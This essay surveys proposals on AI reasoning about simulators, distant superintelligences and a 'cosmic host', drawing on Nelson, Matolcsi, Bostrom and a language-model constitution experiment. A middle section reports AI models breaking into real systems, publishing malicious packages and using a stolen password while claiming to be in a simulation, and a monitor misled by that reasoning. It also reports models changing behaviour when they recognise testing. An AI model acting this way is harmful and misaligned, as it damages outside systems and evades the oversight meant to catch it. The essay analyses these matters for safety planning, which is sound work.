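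Christiano's point about futility has become stronger since 2015. Language models are trained on text that discusses simulations and acausal trade. Developers could filter this text out, but a user could still raise the subject with one question. A model that couldn't consider aliens would also be useless for research on the Fermi paradox.

It may be more realistic to let an AI think about distant minds but limit what it does as a result. Yudkowsky suggests two ways to do this. Designers could add a check that depends on something the AI directly observes, so that a belief about its surroundings isn't enough to cause a catastrophe. One such check would be an off switch that works whatever the AI believes about who is pressing it. Designers could also set up alarms for when the AI starts to imagine distant superintelligences planning to manipulate it. Neither measure requires them to decide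 whether the copies exist.

### Nelson's plan to deter a rogue AI

The same reasoning could work in our favour if the AI were hostile and the imagined simulators were friendly. Rolf Nelson proposed this in 2007, before Yudkowsky and Christiano discussed the more general problem. Humans would promise that if they succeeded in building a friendly AI, it would later simulate the rogue AIs they might have built by mistake. The friendly AI would fulfil the goals of simulated rogues that left humans alone and give the others nothing. A real rogue AI couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations, so it might leave humans alone in case it was.

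Suppose that a rogue AI gets a value of 1 from taking over the world without regard for humans and 0.999 from taking over but leaving them reasonably free. If its credence that it is in a simulation is *s*, ignoring humans is worth 1 − *s*, because it gets nothing if it is simulated. Sparing them is worth 0.999 either way. It should therefore spare them when

$$s > 0.001$$

A credence of just over one in a thousand would be enough, because sparing us costs the AI so little.

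One objection is that the AI could commit itself first by rewriting itself, before it looked at the outside world, so that it could not understand such threats. Anyone who simulated it would find that punishing it achieved nothing, and would have no reason to run the simulation. But the simulators could commit themselves to punishing such AIs anyway. If the AI expected that, rewriting itself would leave it with 1 − *s*, and it would do better to remain able to understand the threats. Each side wants the other to treat its commitment as fixed, but since they never meet, neither can show that it committed first.

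The plan also fails if the AI has a goal that a simulation can't satisfy. An AI that counts only real paperclips loses nothing when a simulated paperclip factory is shut down. Nelson thought the plan was unlikely to succeed but worth considering because of the stakes. He listed several ways it could fail. For example, the AI might destroy the world before it considered simulations, or its makers might have programmed it to believe that its world was real.

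That last possibility puts Nelson's plan in conflict with Arbital's proposal. An AI that never thinks about distant simulators is safe from hostile ones, but friendly ones can't deter it. Designers would like a loyal AI to ignore simulators and a disloyal one to listen to them, but they have to choose how an AI reasons before they know whether it will be loyal.

### The 2024 debate over paying an AI to spare us

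In 2024, David Matolcsi proposed a version on LessWrong that relies on payment instead of punishment. He suggests that if humans build a superintelligence that shares their values and settle much of the reachable universe, they should simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. If an AI takes over one of these societies but binds itself to leave the humans there alone for at least a billion years, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. The AI must bind itself before it is capable enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. An AI that refuses is not tortured, but it gets at most a server to run on.

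For an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible, sparing Earth costs one planet if its world is real and gains ten if it isn't. If its credence that it is in a simulation is *p*, sparing Earth is worthwhile when

$$10p > 1 - p$$

which means when *p* is above one in eleven, or about 9 percent. The payment is in real planets, so it works even on an AI that cares only about real paperclips. The same sum shows why Christiano's limit on the AI's credence gives little protection from hostile simulators. An AI that put the chance at only 50 percent would still accept an offer this generous from anyone it believed.

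One planet may not be enough to compensate the AI for leaving Earth habitable. If doing so delayed its expansion, it would lose access to whole galaxies. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would deprive it of at most a hundred-millionth of the resources it could otherwise reach, and says the simulators should offer more than that. He thinks enough people would contribute, because they would want their friends and families to survive.

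Nate Soares, who had earlier argued that such schemes wouldn't save us, raised several objections. One is that the payment has to come from possible histories in which humanity succeeds, and these may be extremely rare. If success from here would take 75 lucky coin tosses, only about one in 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> possible histories succeeds, and the resources of all the successful ones might not buy a single star for humans in the rest. Matolcsi replies that the payers needn't share our recent history. The relevant rate is how often civilisations roughly like ours succeed, and he sees no reason to think it is anywhere near that low.

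Soares also argued that the survivors wouldn't know which AIs to simulate. Plausible-looking AIs vastly outnumber those that really arise, so almost all the rewards would go to AIs that never threatened anyone. Matolcsi answered that a young AI couldn't tell the difference either. Suppose half of all civilisations succeed and each of these simulates two takeovers. There are then two simulated takeovers for every real one, so an AI that knows only this should think it has a two-thirds chance of being simulated. The details it learns about its own world don't change those odds if it can't tell which are realistic.

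The crux is whether an AI could be better than its simulators at judging which worlds arise naturally. Soares thinks an AI would favour the simplest explanation of what it sees, and that an explanation becomes much more complicated if it has to pick out one simulation among the enormous number that somebody might run. Matolcsi thinks picking out one real planet is just as complicated. Neither convinced the other, and they discussed betting $100 on which of them a panel of judges would side with.

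Matolcsi doesn't treat the plan as a substitute for safe AI. An AI might refuse to take simulations seriously, or imagine so many kinds of simulators that friendly humans no longer stood out. It might also kill a great many people while taking over, because it could value the quickest route to power more than the planets it would forfeit. The plan would also burden successful civilisations, which would have to fill their simulations with people who were unconscious or who would end up glad to have lived.

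### Bostrom's plan to let alien AIs choose

*Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification* (Bostrom, 2014) considers deliberately giving hypothetical aliens influence over our AI. Humans may not learn in time how to give an AI good goals. As a last resort, they could build one that follows the lead of superintelligences elsewhere, hoping that some of them have values close to ours.

In one version, our AI imagines sending an alien AI a message that describes our situation and asks for a program to run. It then runs the program it believes the alien would have chosen. Nobody sends the message, so the plan requires no contact. The alien might choose a program that carried out the considered wishes of the civilisation that asked, or one that served itself, so Bostrom suggests combining many answers or selecting aliens that are likely to be friendly. Designers would still have to specify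 what counts as a superintelligence in the AI's model of the world before the AI has formed that model.

A second version uses acausal trade. Designers give the AI a minor goal that it can't achieve by itself but that aliens can achieve cheaply, such as the existence of a particular small data file in every region of the universe. Bostrom calls the file a "cookie". Aliens who predict this make the file, and in return our AI does some of what they want. If a few of them care about the species that build superintelligences, some of that influence might go towards protecting us. Let *U*<sub>1</sub> be how well the AI achieves its main goal and *U*<sub>2</sub> the fraction of alien AIs that make the file. Leaving out a tiny extra term, its overall score is

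$$U = U_1(1 + \gamma U_2)$$

where *γ* sets how much the file matters. Suppose that the attempt to give the AI a good main goal fails, and it wants only paperclips. It controls 10<sup>11</sup> galaxies, and *γ* is 0.1. Persuading 1 percent of alien AIs to make the file raises its score by 0.1 percent, so it would give up about 10<sup>8</sup> galaxies for that. Bostrom puts the figure at 10<sup>9</sup>, which is ten times what his formula gives. He then supposes that the aliens capture 1 percent of this value, that 1 percent of them have any human-friendly values, and that those values have 1 percent of the say. He concludes that humans would get a thousand galaxies, but with the corrected figure they would get a hundred. Either would be far better than extinction.

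The result depends on how designers define the goal. If *U*<sub>2</sub> were the fraction of regions that contain the file, and only one region in 10<sup>200</sup> had a superintelligence, no trade could change the score noticeably. The file also has to be easy for a superintelligence to guess but hard for a civilisation like ours to find, so that the AI doesn't reward aliens who can't help. The plan makes sense only for designers who expect their own choice of goals to fail, and it needs an AI that thinks hard about distant superintelligences and lets them influence it, which Arbital's proposal would prevent.

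### When AI models took the real internet for a simulation

No AI is known to have changed its behaviour because of a distant superintelligence, but AI systems have done harm while reasoning that their surroundings were simulated. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic examined four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. Human testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had connected them to the internet.

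In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a password from one of them to enter a security company's live database. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to other copies of the model, which judged that 79 percent of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly identified the systems as real in about 1 percent of its actions. It mistook the security scanners that installed its package for scripted characters in the exercise.

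This incident gives some reason to doubt that an AI will learn from experience that it isn't in a simulation. The model took almost 1,900 actions and explained away nearly every sign that it was wrong. However, the incident was a single run, and Christiano was writing about how a system learns over many predictions.

The effect of the belief itself is harder to establish. In July 2026, Anthropic said that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they thought the targets were simulated. By September the company had backed away from this explanation. Researchers replayed the moment before Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package and added signs that the internet was real. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88 percent of replays, up from about 11 percent, but it went ahead about as often as before. It avoided its original route only when told unambiguously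 that the system was live. Its talk of a simulation may therefore have been partly an excuse to finish the task.

The behaviour of an unreleased research model is better evidence that a model's belief about whether its environment is real can affect what it does. The model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and decided that it was in a sealed replica, but it stopped its attack when it later recognised the name of a real company. When researchers replayed that moment, it stopped in only 5.5 percent of runs. It stopped every time when they inserted a statement into its reasoning that the situation was real, and never when they inserted one that the internet was simulated. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but attacked anyway, because it assumed the company was part of the exercise.

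These incidents resemble only the last step of Yudkowsky's account, in which a belief about simulation changes what an AI does. The models treated the simulation as a reason to think nobody could get hurt. They didn't infer it from the motives of distant minds or try to please a simulator. Developers therefore have reason to care how an AI acts on beliefs about simulation, even if they consider distant superintelligences a distraction.

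The belief can also mislead whoever is watching the AI. When Anthropic tested an AI monitor on the Mythos 5 record, the monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions because it accepted the model's written reasoning that nothing was real. When researchers showed it only the actions, it flagged about half of them. An alarm like the one Yudkowsky suggests would have to avoid being misled in the same way.

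When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 scenario, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models. The newer models took such actions only after saying that their surroundings were simulated. They were right in these tests, so it is hard to know what they would do in a real system that they mistook for a test.

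## The proposal to build AI that respects a cosmic order

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) recommends building a superintelligence that tries to find out what the most powerful beings in existence want, and respects it. This is almost the opposite of Arbital's advice that early AI should not think about aliens at all. Bostrom argues that there is probably a *cosmic host*, meaning one or more entities whose preferences dominate at the largest scale of existence. Its members might be galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. They may have norms, and we may have both selfish and moral reasons to build AI that follows those norms. The paper is an outline, and Bostrom hedges nearly every step, but it is the fullest case against ignoring such entities.

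A critic has arranged the paper's unstated assumptions as a ladder, in which each rung depends on the ones below it:

1. Advanced minds elsewhere are rational in a sense that lets us reason about them.
2. At least some of them can coordinate on a very large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about what happens far away.
4. Some of those preferences bind us morally, or it pays us to follow them.
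5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

If each of the five steps had an 80 percent chance of holding, given the earlier ones, the whole argument would have about a 33 percent chance. At 50 percent each, the chance would be about 3 percent. Nobody has a good way to choose between such numbers, so it is more useful to ask how each step could fail.

### Why there is probably a host

Bostrom gives several ways a host could exist. If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it. If space is infinite and much the same everywhere, it contains infinitely many advanced civilisations. Some theories in physics include other universes, and many religions include a god. Humans might also create a host by building superintelligence.

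Having several routes to the conclusion makes it more probable. Suppose we give a one in three chance that the simulation hypothesis is true, one in two that the universe is big enough, and one in five that a god exists. If these are independent, the chance that at least one is true is 73 percent.

Another argument that we may be in a simulation relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which every possible result of a quantum event happens in its own branch of reality. Suppose a fair quantum coin decides whether anyone ever runs 999 simulations of people like us. If only one result happens, our chance of being in a simulation is about 50 percent. If both happen, there are 999 simulated histories like ours and two unsimulated ones, so the chance is about 99.8 percent. But Bostrom points out that the expected number of simulated people is the same in both cases when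 each branch is weighted by its probability. A planner who cares impartially about everyone may therefore have no reason to act differently.

The term *host* covers a god, a research team with a large computer and a civilisation past the event horizon. These have little in common, so we can infer almost nothing about what a host wants from a 73 percent chance that one exists. *God, the Cosmic Host, and AI Creation* (2024) treats the host as something that functions as God. It argues that people can't coherently expect a superhuman future for humanity while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists. But someone who thinks humans are among the first intelligent species can coherently hold both views.

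### How a host could influence places it does not control

A host may be unable to reach some regions and unwilling to interfere in others. Bostrom compares the unwilling host to parents who hope their child will take over the family farm but would refuse to inject the child with a serum that guaranteed it. The host might still care what happens in such places, either intrinsically or because of other members. For example, one member might want us to behave well because a second member predicts our behaviour and will treat the first according to that prediction.

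The host could influence us by doing something we care about in its own territory if it predicts that we will comply. For example, a civilisation past the event horizon might create a billion happy lives there only if it expects AIs like ours to treat conscious beings well. A planner who values those lives would then have a reason to build such an AI. This is acausal trade, so causal decision theorists would reject that reason. Perhaps only a superintelligence could predict the host well enough to take part.

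Bostrom also describes ordinary causal ways the host could come to affect us. We might one day meet a more advanced civilisation, simulators might lift a rule against interfering, or a superintelligence that we build might join the host and bring us within its reach. Causal theorists can accept all of these because they involve preparing for something that may later affect us, but none of them applies to a galaxy that will stay out of contact forever.

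### How norms could form

Members of the host might be at war, indifferent to one another or completely united. Bostrom suggests several reasons they might come to agree. Societies that take advice from very capable AI might gradually adopt the same values. AIs that escape their makers' control might, for all we know, usually end up with the same goals. Even enemies can want a common rule, as two countries at war might both want an arbitrator strong enough to make them stop.

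A norm exists when several parties expect one another to follow it. If one party can impose a rule on the rest at almost no cost, the rule is an order. With that distinction in mind, the critic describes three ways cosmic norms could form:

| Route | What it needs | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Contact | Civilisations deal with one another and can make believable commitments | Messages take too long, and each side can check only what happens near the border |
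| Influence without control | Strong civilisations find it cheaper to influence distant regions than to conquer them | Conquest turns out to be cheaper |
| Correlation | Minds that never meet reason alike and choose matching policies | The minds are too different, or use different decision theories |

Contact is the most familiar route, but distance makes it difficult. If two civilisations are 1,000 light-years apart, one that complains about a broken promise must wait 2,000 years for a reply. Correlation avoids the delay but is the least certain route, for the same reasons that evidential cooperation is uncertain.

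The balance of power also affects our reasons to follow these norms. If one civilisation is far stronger than all the others, it doesn't need their agreement, and its "norms" are really commands. We would then have a stronger selfish reason to obey but a weaker moral one.

### Would advanced civilisations want influence?

Some advanced civilisations might not want to affect distant regions. The science-fiction writer Stanisław Lem imagined that they would merge into their surroundings after reaching the limits of growth. Others might hide because they expect strangers to attack. The futurist John Smart thinks that advanced civilisations would avoid sending messages because contact would make younger civilisations more alike, and he considers their diversity worth preserving. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković have proposed that civilisations might shut down most of their activity for billions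 of years, until the universe is colder and each computation takes less energy. These civilisations would still guard their resources but would have no use for treaties.

Armstrong and Sandberg also give the usual answer to such suggestions, which is that even if most of a civilisation opposes expansion, a small group can launch its own probes once they are cheap enough, and one successful launch could be enough to settle a large region. This makes it likely that somebody expands, but it doesn't show that those who expand share any norms. If they are a small minority of advanced civilisations, it is unclear why we should defer to them rather than to the majority that don't expand.

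The assumption of rationality is also open to doubt. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver argues that evolution does not tend to produce human-like intelligence, and that dolphins and octopuses have done well without building radio telescopes. A species could thrive in its own world without anything like our ideas of agreement or obligation. Norms that depend on reasoning about one another's choices would not cover such a species.

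### Why would the norms bind us?

The selfish reason to respect cosmic norms is that doing so may affect what happens to us or to things we care about. Bostrom adds three possible moral reasons.

One argument for respecting a cosmic order is that ordinary morality already tells us to defer to others in some situations. A passenger strong enough to shut the window in a train's sleeping compartment should still leave it open if everyone else wants it open. Guests follow house rules, and immigrants obey laws they had no part in making. The comparison fits beings who might be simulating us, since we would be using their computer, but it fits a galaxy past the event horizon much less well, because nothing we do could inconvenience anyone there.

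A second reason is that the host may know more about morality than we do. Our species has its own odd evolutionary history, and there is no obvious reason to think we are more reliable than the average member of the host. Bostrom suggests imagining how a moral question would look to beings with different origins, and saving resources until we know more. But we can learn from the host's members only if we can find out what they think.

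The third reason, that cosmic norms might be part of what morality is, is the most damaging to the argument for ignoring what we cannot affect. If they are, they would help determine which acts are right even if our acts made no difference to the host. Cancelling out the value of distant galaxies would not remove these norms, because they would be part of the standard by which we judge our options.

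As background to this idea, *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (Bostrom, 2022) treats a society's moral norms as the rules that describe how its members would praise and condemn one another if we idealised them slightly, for example by correcting simple factual mistakes. Bostrom idealises only slightly because people have to live with the reactions of their actual neighbours, who may be angry today even if they would approve after a million years of reflection.

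This rationale fits the host badly, since a civilisation we never meet can't react to us. *Base Camp* also considers two communities, each with the norm that everyone should favour that community. If the two are fairly separate, Bostrom writes, members of one can treat the other's "ought" as a different concept that needn't concern them. Earth and a galaxy past the horizon are about as separate as two communities can be. He also allows for a "higher morality" above that of any one community, but this helps only if something at the cosmic scale is unified enough to provide it.

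### What a good cosmic citizen would do

Bostrom thinks we should raise a superintelligence as parents raise a child to be a good citizen. It would cooperate widely, contribute to the common good and respect the host's preferences. The norms might let it use some of its resources for its own purposes, or for ours. If members of the host were in conflict, it might help make peace, though he warns that clumsy meddling could make matters worse.

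A citizen may also have a say in the norms, but it doesn't get to decide how large a say. Earth would count as much as an empire of a million galaxies if each civilisation had one vote, but would hardly count at all if each joule of available energy had one. Bostrom thinks we ought not to pick the scheme we find fairest and insist on it. He adds that the host might also judge how we reached our decision, so a calculating attitude could itself be wrong.

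AI safety usually aims to make an AI serve human interests or do what its users want. Making an AI respect a cosmic order is a very different goal, and the two conflict when the host wants something bad for people. In the 2022 paper, Bostrom suggests that we may also want the AI to look after us, as children look after ageing parents, and that even a little such care might do us a lot of good.

### Would the host want superintelligence soon?

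The host currently has little influence over places like Earth, which it may not control directly. We don't know its norms, have little motivation to follow them, and can barely affect anything beyond one planet. A superintelligence could do better on all three counts, so Bostrom argues that the host may want us to build one. An AI that fully shared the host's goals would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred a universe without it, which limits the harm it could do from the host's point of view, whereas a quarrelsome AI would be less welcome.

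He then asks whether the host would mind a delay, and considers three effects.

About 60 million people die each year, and Bostrom estimates that about 5 percent of all the humans who have ever lived are alive now. Delaying superintelligence by a year therefore means the deaths of roughly one in 2,700 of everyone who has ever lived. Digital minds could change this calculation, because their number may be doubling every year. If we live in a simulation that ends when superintelligence arrives, delay might also use more of the simulators' computing power. Bostrom tentatively concludes that the host would care comparatively little about any of this.

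He thinks most delays make it more likely that superintelligence never arrives, because humanity might go extinct or become permanently stuck in the meantime. The risk depends on the kind of delay. In one of his examples, a developer with a year's lead over its rivals stops for six months to check its safety measures. This pause is self-limiting because the rivals will catch up. In another, campaigners persuade world leaders to ban advanced AI worldwide for six months. This pause is more likely to become permanent, because opinion may harden and the enforcing agencies may grow during the ban. He expects the host to dislike the second pause more, but admits that the opposite is conceivable, since a race could lead to a war that destroys everything.

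Delaying AI gives researchers more time to learn how to give it the goals they intend, though Bostrom thinks starting early might also help by making the transition less abrupt. It is also unclear what kind of AI the host would prefer. Most people would rather have one galaxy for certain than a 1 percent chance of a hundred, so an AI with human values might be easily satisfied and a good neighbour. But if most members of the host are AIs that escaped their makers' control, and all such AIs end up with the same goal, they might prefer that we fail to control ours too.

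Bostrom calls the direction of this last effect very unclear, and it could easily outweigh the others. Suppose that a good cosmic citizen is worth 1 to the host, a hostile AI −1 and no superintelligence 0. Without a delay, there is a 10 percent chance that nobody ever builds one, and an AI that somebody does build is equally likely to be good or hostile. The expected value is 0. A delay raises the 10 percent to 12 but makes the AI 60 percent likely to be good. The expected value is then

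$$0.88 \times (0.6 - 0.4) = 0.176$$

so the host should favour the delay. If the delay instead made the AI only 40 percent likely to be good, the result would be −0.176. The case against delay therefore holds only if the AI's character stays much the same, and Bostrom does restrict it to cases in which everything else is equal. He also says that the host may well want us to solve the problem of controlling AI first, provided that waiting doesn't greatly raise the risk of never building it.

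Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reaches a similar view without relying on the host. He calls aliens, simulations and trade between superintelligences "arcane" but relevant and important, and sets them aside to consider only people alive today. If superintelligence would raise their remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, building it now lengthens their expected lives unless it has more than about a 97 percent chance of killing everyone. When he adds safety research to the model, he often recommends moving fast towards the capability and then pausing briefly before full use.

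That brief pause resembles the one by the leading developer, which the host would mind least. But the two papers reach it for different reasons, since the 2026 argument is driven by deaths that count for little in the 2024 one. *Full speed ahead* objects to the later paper as a case for accelerating AI, which Haggstrom finds abhorrent in present circumstances. The host argument does little to support or weaken his position, because no one knows whether its most important term is positive or negative.

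### Can anyone find out what the norms require?

Bostrom's guesses about the norms are that we should avoid harming things the host probably cares about, cooperate where everyone can gain, secure resources and later place them under cosmic norms, and be modest. The critic suggests a minimal list that many rational civilisations might accept: keep accurate beliefs, give some weight to every being that matters morally, put preventing extreme suffering first, cooperate with similar minds and avoid irreversible steps.

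Most of this is good advice, but people can accept it without believing in a host. The host would change our plans only if it wanted something that we wouldn't otherwise do, and guesses about what that might be conflict. Securing resources means expanding into space, but a host that shared Smart's concern for diversity might want us to stay at home and keep quiet. We have no grounds for deciding which of these the host would reward.

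Bostrom expects a superintelligence to be better than we are at working out the norms. It would reason better, but it would still lack evidence about some civilisations. Telescopes might reveal one within our view, but an AI could only infer what minds past the event horizon probably want.

The AI's makers could not check its inference either. If it reported that the host wanted most of our galaxy left to someone else, they could not tell whether it had discovered a norm, made a mistake or was justifying a goal it already had. One cautious option is to give cosmic norms a very small weight in the AI's decisions and increase that weight only as evidence accumulates, but someone would still have to decide what counts as evidence.

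There may also be no host yet. If humans are among the first advanced civilisations, nobody has agreed on any norms for us to discover. The values we gave our AI might then influence any later norms, and we couldn't choose those values by deferring to existing norms.

### How language models respond to cosmic norms

The critic later tested whether current language models would act on such norms if instructed to, and reported the results in *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI*, posted on LessWrong in March 2026. ("ECL" is evidential cooperation in large worlds, and "ASI" is artificial superintelligence.) The experiment started from a 37-clause set of principles modelled on an early constitution that Anthropic had published for its AI. Six AI "delegates" proposed amendments. According to the project's website, *Cosmic Host Moral Parliament*, five represented schools of ethics, such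 as Kantian and virtue ethics, and the sixth represented the host. A language model then combined the amendments into two constitutions, one written as if the host had a 10 percent chance of existing and the other as if the chance were 90 percent.

The models faced 30 dilemmas adapted from science fiction, fantasy and indigenous stories, either after reading a constitution or without one. In each, they chose between putting human welfare first, preventing suffering, and following cosmic norms. Most models went through the set three times.

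Without a constitution, Gemini 3 Pro chose the cosmic answer 18 percent of the time. Two versions of Claude Opus chose it 3 to 7 percent of the time, and two GPT-5 models 0 to 11 percent. The 90 percent constitution raised Gemini's figure by 17 percentage points, and the 10 percent one lowered it by 15. Claude models moved much less towards the cosmic answer. This is how their choices changed under the 90 percent constitution, in percentage points:

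| Model | Human welfare | Preventing suffering | Cosmic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −18 | +15 | +4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −14 | +5 | +10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −3 | 0 | +3 |

Nearly all the models ranked the cosmic answer last. The GPT models mostly favoured preventing suffering, so "human-centred" describes some models better than others.

Gemini's shift might have come from reasoning or from words like "alien" and "simulation" in the prompt. To find out, the experimenter wrote a constitution that left out everything cosmic and kept only the advice to choose policies that would work well if similar agents everywhere adopted them. Gemini 3 Pro shifted even more, by 25 points, which suggests it was responding to the structure of the argument. But the new constitution also lacked the old one's rule giving absolute priority to preventing severe suffering, and that could explain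 part of the change.

Separate questions about Newcomb's problem gave mixed evidence. With the 90 percent constitution, Gemini 3 Pro's answers moved 29 points towards evidential decision theory and Claude Opus 4.5's moved 12, although Opus had hardly moved towards the cosmic answers. One version of the open model OLMo 3.1 chose more cosmic answers but moved towards causal decision theory, so it was probably matching words rather than following the argument.

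The experimenter also had models discuss Bostrom's paper at length. One copy of Claude Opus 4.1, instructed to be sympathetic to the host, gave in to its critic after about 22 turns. Even Gemini defended its most cosmic proposals by arguing that they would help our own civilisation survive, a pattern that *ECL-pilled models write constitutions for ASI* calls "anthropocentrism dressed in cosmic language".

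Some of the objections raised in these discussions are good regardless of who makes them. One, from Opus 4.1, is that deferring to simulators and deferring to aliens require entirely different justifications. Another, from Gemini, is the "False God Exploit", in which attackers take advantage of an AI's willingness to obey the host, much as Pascal's mugger takes advantage of fanaticism.

The results are fragile. Three runs of 30 dilemmas make 90 answers, so a change of 3 points is about three answers. AI models wrote both the dilemmas and the constitutions, and the experimenter acknowledges that the tests may measure how models handle science fiction. In two group discussions, Gemini 3 Pro had the 10 percent constitution but insisted that it expressed about 90 percent confidence. In one of them, it also accused the other models of inventing the more modest wording.

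A model's choices in such tests also depend heavily on how its developer trained it. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the next version, gained only 12 points from the 90 percent constitution, and its answers were closer to those of the Claude and GPT models. If one update can change a model's attitude that much, the attitude is weak evidence of what a superintelligence with different training and far more knowledge would conclude. Neither current models' loyalty to human interests nor Gemini's greater openness is therefore evidence for or against Bostrom's claim that such a mind would recognise reasons we can't yet see.

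## What belongs in an AI safety plan

A possibility can be worth taking seriously without belonging in a safety plan. Researchers who spend a year on simulators or a cosmic host can't spend that year on the AI systems people already use.

### What current plans cover

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) grew out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It divides the work into four areas: assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them once they are running, and helping society withstand failures. The dangers it covers include cyberattacks, biological weapons, sexual deepfakes, psychological harm to users and AI that escapes human control. The main report doesn't mention simulators, aliens or distant minds.

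AI safety planning covers two related problems on Earth. AI agents that serve different people may come into conflict or collude, and some models now recognise when someone is testing them and change their behaviour. Apollo Research, a testing company, saw so much of this in Anthropic's Claude 4.6 that it decided its tests couldn't provide reliable evidence about the model's alignment. Believing "this is a test" is much like believing "I am in a simulation", so safety researchers already study how an AI acts on such beliefs, whether or not simulators exist.

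By the end of 2025, at least 12 AI companies had their own safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from advanced AI. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public record of changes to the policy, which deals with matters such as AI that could help with chemical and biological weapons or compress two years of AI progress into one, but nothing in the record concerns minds beyond Earth.

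OpenAI (2026) calls its Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. According to C# Corner's *OpenAI Updates Framework to Tackle AI Risks*, one of the company's five criteria for flagging dangerous capabilities is that the risk must be measurable. Nobody can measure how likely simulators are to end our world. Both companies' frameworks are about what AI systems might do, so neither has an obvious place for an outside entity.

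In 2002, Bostrom published a list of existential risks, meaning events that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Among the sudden disasters, he included the possibility that we live in a simulation and someone shuts it down. He ranked these disasters roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction. Shutdown came third, just ahead of a badly programmed superintelligence, though he meant the ranking mainly as a basis for discussion. He thought it would be dishonest to leave shutdown out unless somebody refuted the argument for it. He also listed conquest by aliens, which he considered very unlikely any time soon.

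Bostrom's list and a safety plan differ partly in purpose. Bostrom was listing ways the world could go wrong, and such a list should include threats nobody can do anything about. A plan is a set of actions, so a threat belongs in it only if it changes what people should do.

### Three policies

Planners could leave out every entity that they can't affect or understand. They would lose almost nothing by doing so, and it would protect a lab from anyone who claims to speak for beings that simulate our world. The lab could still pay attention to what its AI believes about such entities. But its plan would also leave out the occasional entity that the lab could usefully prepare for.

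A less strict policy is to include an entity only where some present design choice would do better if that entity exists, as the shelter does if the hostile fleet arrives. Most entities fail this test for most choices, so the plan stays short. But the result may depend on guesses about aliens or simulators that nobody is in a good position to make.

Planners could also defer the question of what we owe to distant minds, or want from them, to people and AI systems that will know more. Until then, planners would try to keep the choice open.

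Under all three policies, a lab should not put a greeting to the simulators in an AI's code. The policies differ when a lab is about to launch an AI to found colonies. If the lab leaves aliens out of its plan, it will launch the AI without rules for meeting them. If it applies the test, it will write the rules first, because it may have no chance to correct the AI later. If it defers, it will postpone the launch or rely on the AI to work out the rules on the way.

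### The case for waiting

Most questions about distant minds have no obvious deadline. Even a long delay would put only a tiny share of the reachable galaxies out of range, and people can postpone these questions without postponing AI. Whoever takes them up later may also be much better at philosophy, especially if AI systems can help.

The prospect of new evidence is a less reliable reason to wait. Casper and Mindermann describe a dilemma about emerging risks, in which early precautions may turn out to be unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence may mean neglecting a real danger. Evidence eventually arrives for most AI risks, but it may never arrive for simulators, and it can't arrive for what is happening now in galaxies past the cosmic horizon. Planners who defer those questions are therefore relying on better reasoning to answer them.

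Suppose that the right answer to some question about distant minds is worth 1,000 units and a wrong answer is worth nothing. Planners who decide today have a 20 percent chance of being right, while their successors would have an 80 percent chance. There is also a 5 percent chance that somebody makes the right answer impossible to carry out in the meantime. Waiting is then worth

$$0.95 \times 0.8 \times 1{,}000 = 760$$

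compared with 200 for deciding today. Waiting remains better unless the chance of losing the option is above 75 percent. But removing the 5 percent risk would gain another 0.05 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 40 units, so the planners should be willing to spend up to 40 units on keeping the option open. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning explains why someone who wants to defer a question might still want a little work on it now.

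### How waiting could close options

The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that tries to prevent worst-case outcomes from AI, has described in detail how an option might close. Its example concerns AIs that bargain with each other and doesn't involve distant minds, but an AI from Earth that met an alien AI could face the same problem. DiGiovanni, in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, defines a *safe Pareto improvement* as a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them better off, whatever strategies they started with. (In the formal version, they may also be equally well off.)

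Suppose two AIs have to divide 100 units of resources. Each commits to demanding 60 before learning that the other has done the same, so they go to war. The war destroys 70 units and the winner takes the remaining 30. If each has an even chance of winning, each expects 15. Suppose instead that they had agreed beforehand to simulate any war and honour the result. The winner would take all 100 units, so each would expect 50. Neither AI has to lower its demand or accept the other's idea of a fair division. If their demands are compatible, the agreement changes nothing.

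Another kind of safe Pareto improvement uses a *surrogate goal*, an extra goal that draws threats away from what an AI's makers care about. For example, they might make the AI dislike a certain kind of worthless metal ball and give in slightly more often to threats to make these balls than to threats against people. A blackmailer would then do better by threatening to make the balls, and carrying out that threat would hurt nobody.

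Under the agreement to simulate wars, an AI may demand more because it has less to fear from war. It might demand 60 units if it expected a simulated war, but only 50 if it expected a real one. Other AIs could then refuse to take part, and researchers haven't settled exactly what would reassure them. One possible condition is that an AI must make the same demands it would have made if it had known from the start that the other side wouldn't join. If that condition is necessary, it is more likely that an AI must adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments, so developers who put off the subject might act too late.

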